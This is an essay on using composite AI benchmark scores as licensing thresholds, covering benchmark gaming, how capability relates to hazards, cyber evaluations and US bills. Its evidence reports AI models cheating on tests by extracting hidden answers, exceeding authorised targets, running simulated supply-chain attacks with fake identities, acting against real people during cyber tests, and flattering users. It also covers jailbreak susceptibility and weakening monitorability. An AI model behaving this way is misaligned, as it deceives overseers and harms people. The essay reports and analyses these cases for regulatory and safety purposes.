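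Rotating the questions limits the damage from leaks, but someone has to keep writing hard ones, which may be expensive. In Esposito and Zhang's data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. However, micro1 benefits if people believe that such experts are scarce. Developers can also learn a test's style even when the questions change. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and topics popular on Chatbot Arena, even though its users write their own prompts. Each new set of questions also lets a developer who scores just below the threshold argue that the test has become harder.

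It would be better to keep the tests and weights fixed and draw random questions within each test than to randomise which tests count. Suppose B's developer has raised its writing result to 70, and the regulator then draws three of the four tests by lot. B passes half the time instead of always, but before any gaming it would already have passed a quarter of the time, whenever the draw left out biology. Two identical models could also end up with different legal status, and it is hard to see how a developer could appeal against a random draw.

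Outside testers make it harder for a developer to choose which results to report, but only if they are independent and have enough access. METR's October 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report fell well short of these conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's own report and that the company could redact or veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. A licensing tester would need access to the model itself and a right to publish its conclusions, although developers would reasonably want to keep some technical details confidential.

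Testers can also become a bottleneck. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents took action against real people during one of them. The institute announced on 1 October that it could resume most testing. If a licence depended on a single tester, a pause like this would delay every application or force the regulator to decide without test results.

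To counter selective reporting, Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every result permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. A licensing body could similarly record every formal attempt, which would make the process more open. Developers could still contest a result if the body allowed a retest after a faulty run.

A regulator could also assume that everyone games the score a little, and raise the competence threshold from 60 to 65. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design rules that anticipate gaming, but only when the costs of changing a result have a convenient mathematical form. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls that requirement strong and somewhat unrealistic. Making a rule harder to game can also be unfair. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that it widens the gap between the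 burdens that advantaged and disadvantaged groups face in meeting the rule. In licensing, a start-up that couldn't afford to gain the extra five points would be denied a license because its richer rivals game the score.

Penalties deter false reports only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $50 million to a developer and the regulator catches one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed $500 million. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator used the developer's stated method and got a much better result than the developer reported, the regulator's result would count. This rule is sensible because it corrects the score without requiring proof of intent. A heavy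 fine should require such proof, along with a hearing, because a model can do badly for innocent reasons. No penalty would address B's improvement in writing, which is legal.

Continuous monitoring after release could reveal a gap between a model's score and its behaviour in use. It is the best of these defences against a specially prepared test version, but AISI warns that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. Monitoring also requires records of what people do with a model, which reduces users' privacy somewhat. New evidence could lead to the loss of a licence at any time, so a developer would need to see the evidence and have a chance to respond, except perhaps in an emergency.

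## Does a high general score show that a model is dangerous or can be trusted?

Even if nobody games the score and every test runs properly, the score measures only how well a model does on a broad set of tests. A regulator looking for hazards needs to know whether the model could help someone do serious harm. A hospital deciding how much authority to give a system needs to know whether it will do the job reliably and stop where it should. General ability is some evidence of both, but it is much better evidence of danger than of trustworthiness.

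### How closely danger follows general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared 26 chat models from 2024 and earlier. They calculated the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks and used it as a general capability score. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on questions about dangerous biology, dangerous chemistry and hacking. The rank correlations were 0.88, 0.81 and 0.86. (The study prints them as negative numbers because it counts a higher result as safer.)

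These are strong correlations, given that the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another. But the hazard questions tested knowledge, and a model that knows how an attack works may not be able to carry one out.

More recent data show a similar pattern for ordinary skills. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46, but these correlations with the ECI are partly circular because the ECI uses the same benchmarks.

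Epoch also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, but a licensing threshold has to separate models that are much closer in ability. Suppose the correlation between general ability and a hazard is 0.88 across all models, but the standard deviation of general scores near the threshold is a quarter of what it is overall. If the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation among models near the threshold is about 0.42.

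### The models a licence exists to catch

Even a correlation of 0.88 leaves exceptions. Suppose a regulator worries about the 10 models out of 200 that are best at dangerous biology, and requires a licence for the 20 with the highest general scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the rule will catch about eight of the ten. If the regulator instead examines the top 40, it will miss fewer than one in twenty of the dangerous models. The general score is therefore a decent screen if the regulator sets the threshold low and has the capacity to examine many harmless models.

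The calculation assumes that every model roughly follows the general trend, but specialised models don't. Some would get the misleadingly low ECI that *Epoch AI* warns of, and many would get no score. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and can't answer exam questions or fix software, so it couldn't produce the four benchmark results that the ECI requires. The same is true of MegaSyn, the drug discovery tool that found toxic molecules. A hazard rule that relied only on a general score would exempt such tools by default.

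General-purpose models behind the frontier can also be dangerous. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, is six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's cyber index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the model still built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. A threshold that rises with the frontier would eventually exempt a model like this.

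### A four-point gain and a solved cyber range

A hazard can change a lot while a general index moves only a little, as happened between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The ECI scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the other general scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The security company Irregular ran the first three cyber tests and describes them in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. AISI built the last test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

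| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 47 | 53 |
| Attacks on real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | never succeeded | always succeeded |

Zero Energy has stronger defences than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and that an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth.

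Frontier models have recently gained four ECI points about every three and a half months. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a four-point gain would raise a model's expected result from 50 to 60 per cent. The slope would have to be about 1.5, seven times that of ARC-AGI, for the same gain to raise it from 5 to 95 per cent.

One possible reason for the jump is that an attack on a network has many steps that all have to work. If an attack needs 20 independent steps, a model that completes each one 80 per cent of the time has about a 1 per cent chance of finishing. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 82 per cent. A steady improvement in general skill can therefore look like a sudden change in what an attacker can do.

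The result has limits because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular found that neither Sol nor Astra could solve any challenge in its hardest category.

An ECI threshold of 165 would have separated Sol from Astra, but nothing in the index would have led a regulator to choose that number. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, and AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for it. The general index contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists nine tests for version 4.1.1 of its index, and none of them covers cyberattacks.

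Epoch's separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cyber benchmarks, is a better guide to this danger. It also covers an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that has no general ECI. But Epoch scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so a regulator can't use it to tell whether cyber skill is growing faster than other abilities in the long run. An average within one field can also hide important differences between skills. As the table shows, a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at avoiding detection.

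### Ability, reliability and behaviour

A benchmark score shows little about how a system fails. Suppose two systems each answer 90 per cent of a hospital's test questions correctly. The first gets every question about children's doses wrong and the rest right, while the second makes mistakes at random. The hospital can use the first safely for everything except children's prescriptions, but a pharmacist has to check all of the second system's answers.

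Ren and colleagues also tested whether more capable models behave better. A positive correlation in this table means that they do:

| Test | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

More capable models were better at identifying the right thing to do, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, while tests of behaviour measure something else. They warn against relying on that distinction without checking each test. Accuracy also had a correlation of only 0.20 with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Calibration matters in a hospital, where a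 system should ask for help when it is unsure.

The newer evidence is mixed. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra's rate was 51 per cent, a large improvement on Sol's 92 per cent, and Astra also got slightly more questions right. But Sol guessed nearly every time it didn't know, even though it had one of the highest general scores of any model in the summer of 2026. Astra also did worse than Sol on one of Artificial Analysis's tests of professional work, which covers 44 occupations, even though its overall score rose by six points.

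METR (2026) also detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR notes that the wording of the test instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Astra behaved very differently in different tests. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it faced a difficult or impossible task without production safeguards, while Astra never did. But Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra attacked software supply chains in 29.2 per cent of AISI's simulations, creating fake identities and adding malicious code to simulated open-source projects. The results don't contradict each other, because the situations differed, but a regulator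 that saw only OpenAI's test would have been far too confident in Astra's safety.

A high score doesn't prove ordinary competence either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks came from one small organisation, and other employers might be easier to satisfy. But employers need this kind of evidence, and the general index doesn't provide it.

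### One model released under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can use Mythos, and they have to apply.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, a record at the time. Mythos has the same underlying abilities, so a good measure of those abilities should give it the same score. An ECI threshold of 170 would therefore treat both models the same way, even though releasing Mythos to the public would be a very different decision from releasing Fable.

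If testers left the safeguards on, Fable might refuse hacking tasks and score lower on a cyber test. The score would then combine what the model can do with what it refuses to do. If an attacker later got around the safeguards, the model would be more dangerous than its score had indicated. Testers would learn more by first measuring what the model can do with safeguards off, as AISI did on Zero Energy, and then separately measuring how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

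More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. Ren and colleagues tested how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The correlation between resistance and general capability was between −0.28 and −0.43, depending on the method of attack, so more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. Those results are from 2024, and today's safeguards may work differently.

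A developer can also weaken a safeguard or widen access without changing the model's capability. A licence based only on the score would stay valid after such a change. Vanschoren points out that the sources of systemic risk in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI include a model's tendencies, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and how people oversee it. A capability score doesn't properly measure any of these.

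### Dangers that nobody has a test for

The best argument for using a general score is that people can write hazard tests only for dangers they have thought of. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. The next dangerous ability could emerge the same way, so a jump in general ability would be a reason to look for it.

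Existing hazard tests also have gaps. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations but notes that many cover only a very specific problem and many rely on AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Cyber tests are fairly mature, but tests of harmful manipulation are at an early stage.

Even the mature tests become too easy for newer models. Astra scored 100 per cent on the ExploitBench benchmark. AISI reports that some recent models succeed nearly every time on the longest tasks in one of its cyber test suites, so it has to limit how much text they can process to get a usable measurement. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* likewise describes models as saturating many established tests of cyberattacks. The problem extends beyond cybersecurity. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to stay challenging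 for years "are saturated in months".

Specialised tests can take longer too. Artificial Analysis had published a general score for Astra by 9 September, nearly three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. Academic evidence lags further behind. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median published evaluation tested a model 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time, or about nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The gap was 3.52 points among papers with stated test dates, so uncertain dates may explain some of the larger gap.

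These are good reasons for a regulator to watch general scores, but they don't justify basing a licence on one. A sudden rise suggests that something may have changed but doesn't show what, and the right precaution depends on what changed. Better protection against hacking, for example, does nothing about manipulation. General indices also give no warning about a specialised biology model. If a model's general score jumps while its results on every hazard test stay flat, the regulator should first find out whether those tests are too easy, too hard or aimed at the wrong danger.

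## Which decision rules could make responsible use of a composite score?

A general score can be wrong about particular models and still be useful, depending on how a regulator uses it. The simplest rule requires a licence whenever a developer's model reaches a set score, such as 60, with no further decision by an official. Other rules use the score only to choose which models to examine. Still others rely instead on separate hazard tests, facts about the company or an expert review of each model.

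### The case for a single trigger

With a published trigger, a developer can run the tests, put the results into the formula and know within days whether it needs a licence. Its investors and insurers can make the same calculation. The regulator spends little on each case, and two models with the same results get the same treatment. Expert review can't guarantee this consistency. For example, federal and state examiners rated the same American banks differently.

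A trigger also works when the regulator is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a pre-release review constrains developers only as far as the reviewing agency's capacity allows. Its example is the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If five developers finish new models in the same month, a small agency has to delay some of them or approve them without adequate review. If somebody has checked the test results, a formula can classify all five in an afternoon.

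The best argument, though, is that an official who can approve or block each release can favour a company that supports the government or punish one that criticises it, and outsiders would struggle to prove either. The June 2026 presidential order on frontier AI gives some reason to worry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the order's classified standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. A company that suspected unfair treatment could not cite a public standard to support its case.

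These are serious advantages, but a composite offers less of them than a simpler number would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why regulators tend to choose computing power, revenue or spending. A firm can be much surer of its revenue than of whether its model scores 154.98 or 155.07. The World Bank's changes to China's data also show that favouritism can enter through the method. A formula is still a real improvement, because it moves discretion from individual cases to the choice of tests and weights, where officials use it less often and, if they publish the rule, in public view.

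### General benchmarks in licensing proposals

At least one campaign group wants general test scores to be part of a licensing line. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes national regulators for models above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". It describes three licences:

- a training licence for any model that will take more than 10^25 operations
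- a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second
- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability

The proposal gives numbers for compute but names no benchmarks and no way of combining them. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds.

ControlAI has a better reason than most to care about general capability, because the danger it fears most is an AI that surpasses people across many domains, and general capability is close to being that hazard itself. Even so, the group doesn't rely on general measures alone. It would prohibit certain abilities, such as escaping a controlled environment or improving other AI systems, even in models below the thresholds. It would also ban models that surpass human intelligence in general tasks. A composite score's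 weights would matter a great deal in applying that ban, because the best models outperform people at some abilities and trail them at others.

Other definitions depend on how far a model is from the best ones. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if its results on a wide range of general benchmarks are at most a year behind the best. They quote a similar test used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A model meets that test if, on either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

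A threshold set a year behind the frontier moves without a new law, but "a year" needs a precise meaning. If the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 174, Claude Fable 5.2's score, then a year behind means 160 at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The threshold could instead be the score of the best model from a year earlier, which might be 155. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. If the frontier gained only two points in a year, a model three points behind would fall out of scope, though it might be almost as dangerous as the leader.

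They use the definition to decide who should be audited, so a model that crosses the threshold is examined rather than banned. For specialised systems that score poorly on general tests, they suggest additional thresholds for particular risks.

Chemical regulation offers another way to use a moving threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that American law forbids manufacturing a "new" chemical without a licence, and a chemical is new if it isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. An AI regulator could treat a model as new if it scored clearly higher than every model it had already examined. The composite would then measure unfamiliarity, a more modest task than measuring danger. This rule could still miss a specialised model that is unfamiliar but scores low.

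### What a screen catches and misses

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are hazardous, and 80 per cent of the hazardous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones score above the threshold.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Below the threshold | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This is useful as a first stage. Hazardous models make up 5 per cent of the whole group and 30 per cent of the 135, so examiners who start with the 135 find hazards six times as often. This first stage also makes the work possible. Brundage and colleagues think that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. If a full examination takes five people six weeks, and each works 45 weeks a year, examining all 1,000 models would take about 670 person-years, while examining the 135 would take 90.

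The same score works badly as a final decision. Seven out of ten developers required to get a licence would need one only because of an error, and ten hazardous models would reach the public with no further check. The result also depends on the number of hazardous models, which nobody knows. If only five of the 1,000 models were hazardous, the score would flag four of them along with about 100 harmless ones.

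A second stage reduces only one of the two errors. Suppose the full examination correctly identifies 90 per cent of the hazardous models it tests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The number of harmless models that need a licence drops from 95 to about five. But the examiners never test the ten hazardous models below the threshold, and they miss four of the 40 above it, so 14 hazardous models escape the licence requirement instead of ten.

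The regulator can miss fewer hazardous models by lowering the threshold. If a lower threshold caught 48 of the hazardous models and flagged 30 per cent of the harmless ones, the examiners would have 333 models to look at. They would do 198 more examinations to find eight more hazardous models, or about 25 for each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm one missed model could do.

Examining a random sample of models below the threshold would at least help the regulator estimate how many hazardous models the score misses, which it would otherwise learn about only from accidents. If the examiners picked 100 of the 865 models and recognised every hazard, they would have a 71 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten hazardous ones.

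The arithmetic also shows when a trigger is good enough by itself. If crossing the threshold only means registering at a cost of $50,000, the 95 unnecessary registrations waste less than $5 million. Examining 135 models at $1 million each would cost $135 million, so it makes no sense to examine them just to avoid the waste. If a licence costs $5 million, the trigger wastes $475 million, while examining first costs $135 million plus about $25 million for the remaining errors. A mild consequence can follow automatically from a rough score, and an expensive one should wait for an examination. (The ten missed models are a problem either way.)

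### A right of rebuttal

A presumption falls between a trigger and a screen. A model that crosses the threshold counts as hazardous unless its developer shows otherwise, as the EU already allows with its compute threshold. This keeps much of the speed and certainty of a trigger, and lets a developer whose model scored high for an irrelevant reason, such as excellent writing, explain why the duties shouldn't apply.

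Rebuttal will correct only scores that overstate a model's danger. Developers of the 95 harmless models have a reason to use it, but no developer will volunteer that its low-scoring model is more dangerous than it looks. The regulator therefore needs a power, like the one bank supervisors have, to apply the rule to a model that scores below the threshold. Rich companies will also be better at rebuttal than small ones, because they can pay for more tests and lawyers.

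Brundage and colleagues suggest triage, in which officials with technical expertise can grant exemptions quickly. If triage exempted 60 of the 95 harmless models and mistakenly exempted two of the 40 hazardous ones, examiners would have 73 models to review instead of 135. The law must also specify what happens while a decision is pending. Keeping the duties in force protects the public, but it lets a slow agency block a product by doing nothing. Light duties could reasonably continue until the agency replies, while an order that stops a release should lapse unless the agency renews it and explains why.

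### Which models each rule would reach

Four hypothetical models show how the rules differ. Model A scores 60 on every test. It is harmless and comes from a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI. Model B scores 90 in cyber but averages 55. It is dangerous and comes from a company that spends $200 million. Model C is a dangerous biology model from a start-up. It scores 95 on a biology hazard test and can't take the general tests. Model D scores 75 on every test and comes from another company that spends heavily on AI. It is dangerously good at manipulating people, which none of the tests measures.

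| Rule | A (harmless) | B (cyber) | C (biology) | D (manipulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite trigger at 60 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Composite screen at 50 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Line of 80 on each hazard test | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company spends over $1 billion a year | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Safety case for every model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Separate hazard thresholds are the only rule here that applies to B and C but not A. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks with thresholds for particular dangers. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, tracked biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement separately. A model that reached the "High" level in one of them needed safeguards against that danger before release, even if it was weak in the other two. But the companies wrote these thresholds themselves, and Brundage and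 colleagues complain that companies often set the level of unacceptable risk very high in such frameworks and make vague claims about how well the safeguards work.

Hazard thresholds miss D because nobody has a test for its danger. They also produce more false alarms as the list of dangers grows. If each of five independent tests wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models, 41 per cent of harmless models will be flagged by at least one test. To keep that overall rate at 10 per cent, each test could wrongly flag only about 2 per cent.

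A hazard test complements a general screen because their errors differ. Suppose a cyber test caught seven of the ten hazardous models that the composite missed, and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the 855 harmless ones. That would add 50 examinations, whereas lowering the composite threshold would add 198. These figures are invented, but the advantage is plausible because the cyber test measures something a general score barely covers.

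In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of models, using a trigger such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A company trigger avoids some questions about which models count. For instance, if a regulated model helps to discover a more efficient design, it's unclear whether a small model built on that design should be regulated too, and different states could reach different answers.

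They also think frontier regulation should help society learn about risks before clearly dangerous properties emerge, so a rule triggered only by such properties starts too late. A company trigger can cover activities that no model test would reveal, such as how a developer protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. But it misses dangerous models from small companies, like B and C, and doesn't show which of a large company's models a regulator should worry about. A regulator could use spending to decide which companies must report, then use a composite score to help decide which of the reported models to examine first.

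The last rule in the table requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A composite score would be one piece of that evidence. An expert reviewer can consider safeguards, access and supervision together, so this is the only rule that could treat Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differently for the right reason. But the table overstates how well this rule works, because reviewers can examine a model and still misjudge it. They may miss D's talent for manipulation as well.

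Reviewers also depend on what the developer shows them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may approve systems without proper scrutiny. A review can go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes the system, so they want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. A licence based on a composite score could lapse in the same way, for example when the developer gives the model new tools.

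### What American schemes use

The June 2026 order uses a threshold for a single hazard. Agencies test models on classified cyber benchmarks, and a model that crosses the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for voluntary access to the model for up to 30 days before its release to selected partners. The White House had still not published the testing framework in October, when Conner, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

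The order avoids the dilution that comes with a composite score, but it gives developers little of the certainty that makes a trigger attractive. The Federation of American Scientists would keep the final decision with the government but have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation also wants published criteria for choosing the partners who get early access, since the order has none.

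Three bills in Congress would replace this arrangement with a statute. In Hashim and colleagues' comparison, none of them gives a composite score a role. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, requires approval before release and relies on independent organisations to verify developers' safety. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. Its sponsors describe emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Finding that a model poses such a danger calls for judgement about that particular model.

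The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines compute with company size. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the July 2026 version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised:

| Tier | What brings a developer in | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model and on serious incidents |
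| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish a safety framework, have a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Hire an independent verifier for continuing assessment |

In a statement, Congressman Obernolte's office defended the link to research spending as a way to spare smaller innovators. That makes sense, but the two higher tiers repeat the mistake of the 2022 chip rule by using a pass-every-part rule to identify a hazard. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI but had no product to sell would escape the yearly audit because it would have almost no revenue.

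Other recent bills also measure inputs or individual dangers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would require testing by the Department of Energy above a compute threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists dangerous abilities individually, including exploiting software vulnerabilities and speeding up AI research.

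The clearest opening for a composite score is in a less noticed part of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a limit needs a scale, and a general index is the obvious candidate. This would be a demanding use of the index because it relies on differences between scores, and a five-point gain may not mean the same thing at every level or after every refit. The draft also lets CAISI limit the inputs to development, which would be easier to measure.

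### Setting, changing and contesting the threshold

If Congress wanted a federal agency to use a composite, it would have to say so clearly, since courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that even a power to update a compute threshold might not let the agency switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough. For a composite, the statute would need to cover the tests, weights, aggregation rule and threshold, and the agency's power to change each one.

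Giving an agency very broad power creates legal risks. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This standard has been easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test, under which Congress would make the main policy decisions and leave only details to agencies. Deciding how much weight to give cyber and biology in the score could look like a policy decision. Under the newer "major questions" doctrine, courts also expect clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic or political importance. Congress could reduce both risks by naming the dangers and stating which error the agency should try hardest to avoid.

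Changing the score could take longer than the score stays useful. Once an agency has dealt with public comments, it normally has to wait another 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did with the waiting period for a chip export rule in October 2023, and Congress can shorten the process or set deadlines. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary includes no power to lower them. Congress would probably have to act again if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

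The same bill has a good procedure for contesting an emergency order. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but that order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, expires after 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. After that, the developer can go to court.

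A composite score could serve as evidence at such a hearing, and the developer could answer it with other evidence about the model. Under a pure trigger, the developer could dispute only whether the testers had calculated the score correctly. It would lose if the score really was 61, even if it had strong evidence that its model was harmless.
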